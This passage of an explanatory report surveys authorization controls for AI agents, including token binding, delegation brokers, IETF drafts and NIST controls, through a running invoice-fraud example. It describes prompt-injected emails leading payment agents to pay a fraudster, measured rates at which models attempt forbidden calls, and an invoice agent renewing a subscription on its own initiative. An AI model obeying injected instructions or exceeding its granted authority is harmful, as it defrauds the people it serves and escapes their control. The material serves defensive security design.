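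Those 50,000 words may include the supplier's email, the employee's instructions and unrelated mail that the assistant opened while searching. Rao and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues, who show that timestamps and details of activity can help identify a user even without names. Sharing the logs may also breach the law or a company's promises to its customers. Logging only a token's fingerprint protects the credential but not the content of the email.

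The revocation controls also reduce employees' privacy. With introspection on every call, the authorization server's operator can see when and how often an employee's agent uses each service. CAEP's session presented event can help a company find abnormal activity, but it also lets the company track an employee across services.

Even a good detector can produce more alarms than people can check. Suppose a detector with the error rates of Anthropic's reviewer for coding agents (0.4 per cent false alarms and 17 per cent misses) monitored an agent making 20 calls a minute around the clock, or 28,800 a day. It would raise about 115 false alarms a day. If one call a day were harmful, only about one alarm in 140 would be real, and the detector would miss the harmful call on roughly one day in six.

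Software can respond to alarms faster than people can, but cutting off an agent after each one would stop legitimate work more than a hundred times a day. An attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose to shut the agent down. Kasselman and colleagues allow milder responses, such as reducing the agent's privileges or checking the policy again before it continues. For the payment agent, a warning could suspend payments to new accounts until the employee had phoned the supplier, while payments to accounts already in the register continued.

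## Four agent frameworks tested against a hijacked model

Monitoring can catch a misbehaving agent only after it has started to act. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose study appeared on 31 August 2026, apply a stricter test, which assumes that an attacker controls everything the model produces. The system passes only if the agent still can't do more than someone explicitly authorized. A stolen credential must also be useless to any other program, and the log must show whose authority was behind each action.

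They take this assumption from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, whose experiments support it. The experiments used 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. Two detectors from Meta could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the user had asked only for a summary, a Llama model still replied to 54 per cent of the emails that claimed permission, and a version trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88 per cent.

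### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi trust the identity services and enforcement points but no agent's model. They consider four threats, shown here in the invoice errand:

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The fraudster's email makes the payment agent use its right to pay for the fraudster's benefit |
| Token theft and replay | A thief copies the payment agent's token and uses it from another computer |
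| Privilege escalation | The email makes the assistant request a wider scope or call a tool that the errand doesn't need |
| Compromised sub-agent | The payment agent holds access to the whole mailbox, so an attacker who takes it over can read everything |

From these they derive eight requirements:

| Requirement | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Trace every agent's authority cryptographically to a person's grant |
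| Attenuation | Let each handover narrow authority and never widen it |
| Sender-constrained credentials | Tie each token to the program that received it |
| Short life | Issue credentials that expire quickly |
| Rotation | Replace keys and secrets automatically |
| Revocation | Withdraw authority and make sure that enforcement points learn of it promptly |
| Audit | Keep a tamper-evident record that links each privileged action to its delegation chain |
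| Enforcement outside the model | Never let the model make the access decision |

Enforcement outside the model matters most, because anyone who controls the model also controls the permission decisions it makes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly allows a reviewing model to flag doubtful cases but warns companies never to rely on one alone to prevent effects that must not happen automatically.

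"Outside the model" needs a precise meaning, because a check can sit outside the agent and still rely on a language model, as *ToolFence* (2026) shows. Its judge checks each tool call against the user's request. It also receives the source of each argument (the user, a tool or the agent's own model), which is the information needed to detect the invoice fraud. But the judge is a language model that reads short excerpts of the evidence, so an attacker may be able to mislead it as well. A fixed rule that compares the account number with the supplier register does not have this weakness.

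### Binding a token to a key

Two OAuth extensions make a copied token useless without a private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, build on TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too:

1. The payment agent connects to the authorization server, presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
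2. The authorization server issues a token linked to the certificate, for example by including the certificate's fingerprint.
3. The agent connects to the bank with the same certificate.
4. The bank compares the certificate with the fingerprint and rejects the request if they don't match.

The bank has to request the certificate during connection setup, before it sees the token, so it must decide in advance which of its services require mutual TLS.

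*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) puts the proof in the web request instead, which also suits applications that run in a browser. For every request, the client signs a new proof that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the token is bound to the signing key.

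Either method might have stopped the thief who used Drift's tokens from other computers, as long as the keys weren't stored alongside the tokens. Neither would stop the invoice fraud, because the misled payment agent holds the key itself. A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, where the account number would normally be.

An attacker who runs code inside the client can also use the key without copying it, which Fett and colleagues treat as out of scope. The attacker can also prepare proofs with future timestamps and use them later from elsewhere. A server can prevent the use of proofs prepared in advance by requiring each proof to include a value that the attacker can't predict.

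### Three frameworks and one protocol

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a default runtime to represent common practice. It gives the main agent one broad bearer token, passes the same token to every sub-agent and tool, and lets the model decide which actions are allowed. All four attacks succeeded, which was inevitable because the runtime has none of the eight protections.

To find out whether real systems are similar, they examined three frameworks for building agents and the authorization rules of MCP:

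| System | Method | Threats prevented by default | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a workflow | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Read the specification | Token theft, partly | One fully, five partly |

In the LangGraph test, a script replaced the model and requested forbidden tool calls, which the framework carried out. The script is a fair substitute because the test assumes the attacker controls the model's output. The test can't show how often a real model would make such requests.

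None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the results describe what a developer gets without adding anything. *Human-in-the-loop*, documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, describes an optional LangChain component that pauses for human approval. Since LangChain 1.3.3, whether it pauses can depend on a call's arguments, so a developer could pause `pay_invoice` whenever the account is missing from the supplier register.

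This component applies the developer's rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, if someone added the fraudster's account to the register during the review, the payment would go through despite the rejection.

The AutoGen result matters mainly to companies that already use AutoGen. According to Atlan, a software vendor, Microsoft put AutoGen into maintenance mode in October 2025, two days after releasing the version in the study. Microsoft (2026) names Agent Framework as the successor, but Dantuluri and Sundi did not examine it.

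### An independent audit of tool calls

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) independently supports the findings on LangGraph. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another agent framework) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorized.

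This finding qualifies the row of "none" for LangGraph. A hijacked agent can call only the tools its developer connected, so leaving out a payment tool does offer protection, although it isn't among the eight requirements. Stripe's toolkit adds restricted keys and a list of permitted actions, but passes on the amount and customer the model supplies. The audit did not cover any checks inside Stripe's remote server.

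Mellafe Zuvic also demonstrated the problem with a simulated merchant. A fixed tool call, standing in for the output of a compromised model, asked to change the merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the identical call. ScopeGate asks four questions:

1. Does the company's policy list this tool?
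2. Are restricted arguments, such as the account, among the approved values?
3. Is the amount a real number between zero and the limit?
4. If the policy requires one, does the call have a key that stops the same payment from happening twice?

It denies the call if any answer is no or if an error occurs. The policy must come from the company's own records, with no contribution from any model. Otherwise an email that corrupts the payment could also corrupt the list of approved accounts.

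ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks. Writing them exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because that value is never greater than the limit. ScopeGate also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that received the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but with so few calls tested, it could still wrongly refuse up to about 26 per cent of legitimate calls.

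The audit also gives some idea of how often models request forbidden calls. In a related benchmark, injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in an average of 60 per cent of trials. The average for 15 flagship models was 19 per cent, though some did much worse. In a separate payment test that resembled the invoice fraud, two of the cheaper models each attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials. These figures come from one researcher's collection of attacks.

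The two studies corroborate each other, as Dantuluri and Sundi say, but only on LangGraph, the one system examined in both. Of the two studies, only Dantuluri and Sundi's own inspection covers CrewAI and AutoGen.

### What nine standards provide

Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine standards and token formats with the eight requirements. One of these is OpenID Connect, which adds user login to OAuth. Their ratings, rearranged by requirement, are:

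| Requirement | Fully provided by | Partly provided by |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Attenuation | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
| Sender-constrained credentials | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| Short life | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
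| Rotation | SPIFFE | None |
| Revocation | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Audit | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| Enforcement outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

No standard fully meets more than three of the eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the necessary parts exist but that nobody has combined them for agents that delegate to other agents. Their ratings support this for six of the requirements, but a company could adopt all nine standards and still lack complete revocation and audit.

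The table omits the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP, whose final versions came out almost a year before the study. Including them would improve the revocation row but not the audit row, because they transmit warnings and don't record actions.

The two researchers based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications, and they invite others to check them. Some ratings are generous. Token exchange receives full marks for provenance, although it doesn't require a signature for each handover. Basic macaroons do too, although they don't record which agent added a restriction. According to the text, no standard mandates enforcement outside the model, yet three are listed in the table as providing it. Both can be true only if "provide" means "make possible".

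The tables for frameworks and standards both rate the same MCP specification, and they disagree on three requirements:

| Requirement | Rating among frameworks | Rating among standards | What MCP's authorization text contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Partial | Absent | A duty to rotate refresh tokens for clients that can't keep a secret |
| Revocation | Partial | Absent | No rule of its own |
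| Audit | Absent | Partial | No rule |

"Partial" seems right for rotation, since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rule covers some credentials but not the keys that identify a program. For revocation, "absent" is closer if only MCP's own rules count, although the underlying OAuth systems can revoke tokens. The authorization rules don't cover audit, and only MCP's recommendation elsewhere to log tool use could justify "partial".

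Two other ratings for MCP look too high in both tables. MCP gets full marks for short-lived tokens, though it only recommends them. It gets partial credit for sender-constrained credentials because each token works at only one server, but anyone who steals a token can still use it there. Correcting these ratings would make MCP look weaker but wouldn't change the conclusion that it doesn't meet all eight requirements.

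### How the broker works

To show that the parts can work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a service between the agents and their tools. In the invoice errand it would work like this:

1. The assistant and the payment agent each prove their workload identity to the broker.
2. The employee logs in, and the broker creates a token that represents what the employee has granted.
3. When the assistant hands over the payment, it asks the broker for a new token. The broker limits the token to this part of the task, gives it a short life and binds it to the payment agent.
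4. The payment agent sends its tool call to the broker with the token.
5. The broker checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, whether the right program is presenting it, and whether its limits allow the call.
6. The broker records the delegation chain in a tamper-evident log and passes on the call if every check succeeds.

Revoking a token also cancels every token derived from it. An agent can't delegate a token bound to another agent, so a thief can't use a copied token to obtain a new one.

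The demonstration is about 160 lines of Python. It signs tokens with a secret key that the broker holds, much as macaroon systems do, but an agent must contact the broker to narrow a token's permissions. This central control makes tokens easy to revoke, but anyone who steals the broker's key can create any token, and work stops if the broker fails.

The design is also easiest to use within one company. The bank couldn't verify these tokens without the secret key, which a company would be unwise to share. The accounting service would still need its own bank token, which the broker can't narrow or cancel. OpenAI similarly warns that stopping an agent may leave tokens already issued to other services valid, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

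### What the broker's figures measure

The broker blocked all four threats that had succeeded against the default runtime. It also resisted 11 direct attacks, including attempts to remove a token's limits, widen its scope during an exchange and use the child of a revoked token. These tests are useful for checking whether the code follows the design, although its developers also chose the attacks.

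The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. This says little about the strength of the cryptography. If each signature is 256 bits long, the chance that 200,000 random guesses include a valid one is

200,000 ÷ 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷²

No realistic number of guesses would test that. The altered tokens are more informative because they might have exposed a mistake in how the program reads its input.

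Another experiment measured how much damage a compromised sub-agent could do. The researchers generated 2,000 random delegations in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with the broad bearer token and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

Both numbers follow largely from the set-up. The bearer token permits everything, and the broker permits exactly the actions delegated for the task. If the simulation had delegated 50 actions per task, the broker's number would have been 50. Dantuluri and Sundi put less weight on the size of the reduction than on the fact that the sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with the company's systems. That is an advantage, but a count of actions doesn't measure harm, because a single permitted action could be a payment that empties the company's account.

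Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each token exchange about 5.4. Even if communicating with a separate broker made both steps hundreds of times slower, the delay would be small compared with a model's response time of hundreds of milliseconds or more. The researchers expect the main burden to be running the broker and the identity system.

The evaluation involved no live model or real framework, and it doesn't report how often the broker would refuse legitimate work. That rate matters because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument applies to fixed rules as well as to models. If the broker's token covers only the supplier's old account, it will stop the fraud, but it will also stop a legitimate payment after the supplier changes banks.

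Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells such controls. They chose the eight requirements and then built a demonstration broker to meet them. They have not released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat their measurements, whereas ScopeGate's code is public. They tested only the broker, and its results don't show how well VotalAI's product, LLM Shield, would perform, because LLM Shield relies on its customers' identity providers for sender-constrained credentials, rotation and revocation.

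### Stolen identities and permitted misuse

One attack on the broker succeeded, as the researchers expected. The broker accepts a stolen token if the thief can also present the payment agent's workload identity. Binding a token to an identity therefore protects the token only as well as the company protects the identity. An attacker who takes over the payment agent's computer may be able to present both.

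An attacker who hijacks a model doesn't need to steal credentials, because the agent's code presents the right identity and token for the model. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built checks only signatures, revocation, identity and limits, so it can stop a confused deputy only when the attacker's request falls outside the token's limits.

For invoice 4471, the broker will therefore block the fraudulent transfer only if the token is limited to the supplier's registered account. ScopeGate's list of approved accounts would also block it, but might let a hijacked agent pay a different approved supplier.

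Even a narrow payment limit can allow a payment the company didn't mean to authorize. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be permitted, and no attacker is involved, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments, but not for routine invoices.

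## The IETF draft that combines existing identity standards for agents

Dantuluri and Sundi found the protections an agent needs scattered across nine standards. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman and colleagues try to combine such standards without defining a new protocol. The July 2026 version has six authors, who work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Some of these companies sell identity software, so they have an interest in concluding that existing standards cover most of what agents need.

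### An agent as a workload

Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload (a running piece of software) that repeatedly interacts with a language model and tools. A company can therefore give its payment agent the same kind of identity it already gives a backup program, instead of creating an employee account for the agent.

Not everyone accepts the definition. According to the minutes of a July meeting of WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity, one participant asked whether software with only a client identifier and a secret counts as a workload. Another opposed the draft because it conflated definitions.

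The definition fits best when a company runs its own agents. In his review of the draft (quoted in full in Bu, 2026, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*), Yaron Sheffer points out that a company that rents an agent may be unable to inspect it, install credentials in it or control when its identity ends. Drift was an agent of this kind. The July version does not address Sheffer's point.

### The payment agent, layer by layer

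Kasselman and colleagues call their model the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. Six layers build on one another, while policy and compliance apply to all of them:

| Layer | The payment agent | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The company gives it one name, unique within the company's domain | WIMSE, SPIFFE |
| Credentials | It holds a certificate or token tied to a private key, with an expiry time | WIMSE, SPIFFE |
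| Provisioning | The platform checks the agent's software and environment before issuing or renewing the credential | SPIFFE |
| Authentication | The agent proves to the accounting service that it holds the key | Mutual TLS, signed requests |
| Authorization | It obtains an access token that identifies both the agent and the employee | OAuth |
| Monitoring and remediation | Logs record its actions, and a warning can cut off its access | Shared Signals |
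| Policy | The company decides whom the agent may pay | Left to the company |
| Compliance | An auditor compares the agent's records with the policy | Left to the company |

The authentication layer offers request signing as well as mutual TLS because mutual TLS proves the agent's identity only to the other end of the connection. If a proxy stands between the agent and the accounting service, the service receives the proxy's connection, not the agent's. The agent can then sign each request, including a fingerprint of its content. If the proxy changed the supplier's account number, the signature would become invalid. The DPoP proofs described earlier would not reveal this change because they do not cover the content.

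Version 03 includes a rule in the provisioning layer that the model must never have access to credentials, which Sheffer asked for in June. Bu suggested also putting the credentials behind a component that receives a limited request from the model and can reject it. Such a component could refuse the fraudulent payment if it had the supplier register, but version 03 doesn't require one.

### From individual proposal to working group draft

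The first version, from March 2026, had four authors and offered "a model" for agents. By July, Kasselman and colleagues had changed this to "best practices". In March they were still looking for a working group to take on the draft, and in their slides for that month's IETF meeting they suggested the OAuth group, WIMSE or a new group.

Version 03 followed on 6 July and added OpenAI's Nick Steele and Okta's Aaron Parecki as authors. WIMSE then adopted the draft, and the status page for the Kasselman et al. version, last updated on 9 September, lists *draft-ietf-wimse-aims* as its replacement. Adoption gives the working group control of the text but doesn't make the draft a standard.

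Version 03 does not resolve several of Sheffer's requests. It covers how credentials are issued and renewed but not what happens when a company retires an agent. Sheffer wanted the retired agent's identifier to remain available to investigators, who may need to know months later which agent paid a particular invoice.

Sheffer also asked when an agent needs OAuth, and proposed that workload identity alone should be enough for calls that stay within one domain and involve no delegation. Under this proposal, an agent that backs up the company's own files could skip OAuth, but the payment agent would need it to show that it acts for the employee. Version 03 does not include this distinction, so two developers could follow it and build systems that expect different tokens.

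### The assembly gap

Lombardo, one of the draft's authors, traces the project to an IETF meeting in Montreal, where several groups were designing agent identity separately. Many proposals reinvented token formats and even the concept of workload identity. Lombardo diagnosed an "assembly gap" from this duplication. The authors agreed to use whatever already worked, name anything that was missing, and leave each company's system architecture alone.

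OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now use existing standards to let customers' software log in with workload credentials instead of fixed API keys. But Justin Richer, a chair of the WIMSE working group, said in July that the three implementations differ, according to the IETF minutes.

SPIFFE and OAuth are in wide use, but several of the WIMSE documents on which the draft relies were unfinished in July, so Lombardo goes too far in calling the standards written and the protocols mature. A last call, the group's final review, was only then being requested for the identifier document and was still under way for the credentials document. A company can build the lower layers with SPIFFE today, though it may have to adjust them when the WIMSE versions are final.

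The draft has also led to new specifications. Lombardo lists four, including the agent extension to transaction tokens and the WISE events for workloads. Brian Campbell, another author, wrote in the chat of a June meeting that the draft should not define new things but could identify where new work is needed (IETF, 2026). His claim is more modest than Lombardo's and easier to defend. At the same meeting, Sheffer complained that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026).

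### Tasks, policies and compliance criteria

The draft leaves three things out of scope, and the assembly thesis holds up differently for each.

The first is turning a task, which Kasselman and colleagues call a mission, into permissions. "Pay invoice 4471" might cover only one transfer, or also a late fee and a correction to the supplier's record. The essay *The Mission Shaping Problem* places this step before token services and policy engines, which can enforce limits only after someone has set them. No combination of the standards in the draft produces those limits, so this is a missing rule.

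It is less clear whether a common policy format is needed. Kasselman and colleagues accept any format that people can review, that tracks versions and that every component interprets consistently. They argue that policies depend too much on each company's risks to standardise here. Sheffer replies that companies may still need a common language to exchange policies. For example, the payment company's rule might be "pay only accounts in our supplier register", but the accounting service has no standard way to receive and apply it. Policy languages already exist, and Lombardo mentions AuthZEN, an OpenID standard for asking a policy engine for a decision. Choosing and combining existing work might therefore be enough.

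Compliance criteria differ between industries and countries, so an identity draft can reasonably omit them. Without them, though, an auditor can check an agent only against its owner's policy. If that policy allows the agent to pay suppliers' invoices without further conditions, the auditor may find nothing wrong with the fraudulent transfer.

Permissions for individual tool-call arguments remain unsettled. A discussion about tying OAuth-authorized calls to specific arguments began on the WIMSE mailing list on 1 September and drew 14 messages within three days (IETF, 2026). Rich Authorization Requests can already describe such arguments, but companies still need a common way to connect that description to the call an agent finally makes.

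### Human approval in the middle of a task

Suppose the payment agent has permission to pay suppliers, but its request to pay invoice 4471 contains an account number that is new to the bank. A person should approve this payment, but the employee has closed the browser since the agent started its task.

An approval button in the agent's own application isn't enough, because the bank can't verify that anyone pressed it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require an authorization server to turn the approval into a formal grant. The existing method they suggest is OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA:

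1. The payment agent asks the authorization server for approval and identifies the employee.
2. The server sends a notification to the employee's phone.
3. The employee approves or refuses.
4. If the employee approves, the agent receives an access token.

CIBA keeps the employee's password away from the agent, but the agent has to start the process. A misled agent has no reason to start it, and the bank, which noticed the new account, can't. The agent also supplies the request, so it may describe the payment as a routine invoice. Sheffer points out that ordinary two-factor login protects against an outside attacker, whereas here the main danger is the agent exceeding its authority. CIBA also assumes a separate device, but the employee may already be using the agent on the phone that receives the notification.

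The reverse arrangement comes from Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*. The service that receives the request decides that it needs approval and writes the description. If the payment agent calls the bank directly, the process goes like this:

1. The agent requests the payment with its ordinary token and indicates that it can handle a challenge.
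2. The bank refuses and returns a signed challenge that describes the payment.
3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to a client such as the employee's payment app.
4. The client verifies the bank's signature and sends the challenge to the authorization server that the bank has chosen.
5. The server verifies the challenge, decides who must approve the payment and asks that person.
6. The client checks back until there is a decision, by default every five seconds.
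7. If the person approves, the server issues a short-lived token for this payment, and the client gives it to the agent.
8. The agent repeats its request with the new token, and the bank checks that the token matches both the challenge and the payment.

For the invoice, the main part of the challenge could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "bank",
  "aud": "authorization-server",
  "txn": "a unique transaction number",
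  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "1200.00"},
    "creditorName": "the supplier",
    "creditorAccount": {"iban": "the account number requested"}
  }],
  "reason": "This account is new for this supplier.",
  "act": {"sub": "payment-agent"}
}
```

The `creditorAccount` field is essential here. Rosomakho and colleagues' payment example contains the amount and the payee's name but not the payee's account number. A bank that copied this example would ask the employee to approve a payment of 1,200 euros to the right supplier, and the employee would probably agree while the money went to the fraudster.

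The agent can't change the challenge without invalidating the signature, and nobody may base the decision on the agent's description. The authorization server may narrow what the challenge requests but not widen it. The server can also send the request to someone other than the employee, such as the head of finance. The bank should accept the resulting token only once for a payment, so the token resembles the single-use reservation that Santos-Grueiro proposed.

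A hijacked agent might leave out the signal that it supports challenges. The bank may then be unable to send a challenge, but it can still refuse the payment. The protection fails only if the bank treats a missing signal as a reason to skip approval.

The proposal doesn't give the bank rules for which payments need approval, and it can't make the approver pay attention. If the employee checks the new account number against the fraudulent email, the numbers will match, so the employee has to call the supplier on a known phone number or look in the register. The time limits also have to be chosen carefully. In the published example, the challenge expires after five minutes, which might be long enough for an employee with a phone in hand but not for a manager in a meeting.

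This draft dates from June 2026 and was still an individual proposal, so the bank can't assume that agents support it. According to the IETF notes, some participants in the June meeting thought that late approvals might belong in the application instead. For the payment, that would leave the bank without evidence it can check. Tom Sato pointed the meeting to another draft, in which the agent escalates a decision during its task. That could help an honest agent that is unsure, but it would rely on a hijacked agent to escalate its own actions.

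### Authority tied to a purpose

Some specialists think agents need a new kind of authorization, because the existing controls can all work correctly while an agent continues a task that nobody wants any more. Suppose the employee asks the payment agent to pay a supplier every month until a project ends. The company cancels the project in May, but in June the agent renews its token and pays again. The bank sees an authenticated agent with a valid token for a permitted payment.

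McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, argues that no existing OAuth object represents the approved task. A scope describes permissions, an access token soon expires, and a refresh token only preserves the ability to obtain more tokens. A consent record proves that someone approved something but does not control what happens afterwards. McGuinness proposes a lasting record, also called a Mission:

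1. The agent submits a structured description of the task, with its goal, resources and limits.
2. The authorization server works out the permissions the task needs.
3. A person approves them, and the server stores cryptographic fingerprints of the task and the permissions.
4. Every access token for the task contains some or all of those permissions and refers to the Mission.
5. The server stops issuing and renewing tokens when someone revokes the Mission or it expires.

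If A(M) is the set of permissions approved for Mission M, the server may issue a token T only if

M is active and A(T) ⊆ A(M)

In the example, cancelling one Mission in May would prevent the June renewal, however many tokens the agent had obtained. Someone would still have to cancel it, or connect the project's records to the authorization server. That is easier than finding every token, and it lets the employee's approval affect access after the first grant. The case for a new object is convincing when tasks last weeks and involve many services. McGuinness agrees that it adds overhead without benefit when a task needs only one request.

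For invoice 4471, a Mission helps only if the approved limits include the supplier's registered account. In McGuinness's proposal, the server does not judge whether each action serves the task, and McGuinness says that agents that take consequential actions need a separate enforcement layer. The proposal also covers only one crossing between trust domains, but this payment involves two, from the company to the accounting service and from there to the bank.

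McGuinness also leaves the hardest step open by deliberately letting each server decide how to turn a task into permissions. Two servers could therefore derive different permissions from the same invoice. A registry of standard task types with matching permissions could be added later. Its entry for paying an invoice could require the account number to come from a supplier register, which would supply much of the rule that the IETF draft lacks.

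Widening a Mission requires a new approval, so a company whose agents often discover new needs may approve more than necessary at the start. If the authorization server holds every Mission, an intruder who takes over the server can both issue tokens and alter the record of what people approved.

Despite their slogans, the two sides disagree mainly about how much to add to existing standards. McGuinness reuses the agent identities that Kasselman and colleagues define, and co-wrote the challenge proposal with three of them. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) find "fundamental mismatches" between agents and OAuth in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, but want the OAuth working group to fix them with extensions.

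### Trust between companies that have never met

The IETF draft's method for access across companies works only if the companies' authorization servers already trust each other. This suits the company and its accounting service, which have a contract. It is less useful for agents that find and hire each other's services on their own.

In July, Arndt Schwenkschuster and Yaroslav Rosomakho proposed that each trust domain publish a document describing itself, so that others can find its keys without a private arrangement. According to the IETF minutes, someone asked what such a relationship between domains would mean for authorization. The keys show which domain controls an agent, but not whether that domain is trustworthy, since a fraudster can register one too.

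OpenID Federation addresses this with a third party that both sides trust. Suppose a trade association vets its members and signs a statement confirming each one's keys. The supplier's billing agent presents its own signed description and the association's statement. The company checks both signatures, starting from the association's key, to confirm that the agent belongs to a vetted supplier. These statements can form a chain if one association relies on another.

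This could stop the invoice fraud. If the supplier's billing agent signed the invoice and the company accepted account numbers only from signed invoices, the company would reject an account number sent in a stranger's email. It would still be exposed if the fraudster had taken over the supplier's system. Someone would also have to run the federation, vet its members and accept responsibility for mistakes, which is harder to arrange than the signatures.

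The IETF draft leaves out OpenID Federation, but because that standard already exists, the omission supports Lombardo's diagnosis more than it refutes it. OpenID Federation can establish who sent an invoice, but not what the recipient's agent should do next. *Open World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* gives the example of an agent that asks another company for billing history while preparing a contract renewal. Even if both companies verify each other and issue correct tokens, someone must still decide whether the billing history is part of the task the user approved.

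## NIST: adapting general security controls to agents

The IETF draft leaves compliance criteria to each company. In the United States, an auditor would often take them from NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security requirements, or controls, from which an organisation selects the ones its systems must meet. Its 20 families of controls include access control and audit. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and some private companies choose to.

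Each control has a short statement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains it. Optional enhancements add requirements. NIST also publishes baselines, ready-made sets of controls for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the system to decide whether each selected control is in place.

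The catalogue covers all kinds of information systems, so a company can't claim that its payment agent is exempt. But the general wording leaves assessors to decide what counts as a task or a user when a language model chooses the steps.

### Three controls the payment agent could pass

In the access control family, AC-6 limits the access of users, and of software acting for them, to what is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". It does not specify how broad a task may be, so assessors can disagree about the same system. If the company's documents give the payment agent the task of paying suppliers, one assessor might pass it because it can pay from only one account and can't read mail or edit supplier records. The agent could still send 1,200 euros to the fraudster. Another assessor might fail it because they define the task as paying invoice 4471.

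The identification control IA-2 requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and to link that identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users". The assessor traces the payment agent's token to the employee and passes the system. IA-2 doesn't require the agent to have its own identity. The control IA-9 covers services and applications, but the organisation chooses which ones to include. Even if it includes every agent, an assistant that has just read the fraudulent email will still authenticate correctly.

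AU-3 lists what an audit record must contain, including the time, the outcome and the "source of the event". The bank's record of the fraudulent transfer can meet every requirement while omitting the email that supplied the account number. It lists the payment agent as the source because the agent sent the request. Enterprise Security Tech describes a similar scenario from guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, in which a compromised agent approves payments and its actions look legitimate in the logs.

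### The blanks in the catalogue

The company could close much of this gap with controls that already exist, because some of them have blanks that it can fill in with the facts about its agents:

| Existing control | What the organisation specifies | A useful entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10(5), restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats | The trusted sources, the approved formats or both | The supplier register, as the only trusted source of account numbers |
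| AU-3(1), additional audit information | The extra facts to record | The source of every argument in a payment request |
| IA-9, identify services and applications | The services and applications covered | Every agent, including the assistant |

With the first entry, an assessor could submit a test invoice with a changed account number and fail the system if the payment went through. But another company could enter "incoming invoices" as a trusted source and "well-formed account numbers" as an approved format, and the fraudster's email would satisfy both.

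NIST can reduce this variation with overlays. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, suggesting values for the blanks and adding guidance. NIST (2026) set out its method in an outline for a January workshop:

1. Take the known attacks from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.
2. Match each attack or its remedy to controls in SP 800-53.
3. Mark the controls that the organisation should already have from the moderate baseline.
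4. Tailor the selected controls to the particular use.

The outline applies this method to predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. It adds discussion to all 11 of its sample controls and changes a fill-in blank in the one on vulnerability scanning, but it adds no new requirements.

The draft discussion of AC-6 extends least privilege to "services, models, and pipelines" and limits each to the access required for the system's assigned functions. This is useful because the control then covers the model itself. But the payment agent would still comply, because "assigned functions" can be as broad as "organizational tasks". The sample is only illustrative, and NIST asked reviewers whether it should add controls that the catalogue lacks. NIST also lists SI-10(5), the control that best fits the invoice fraud, as a further candidate for the predictive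 overlay.

### Where the agent overlays stand

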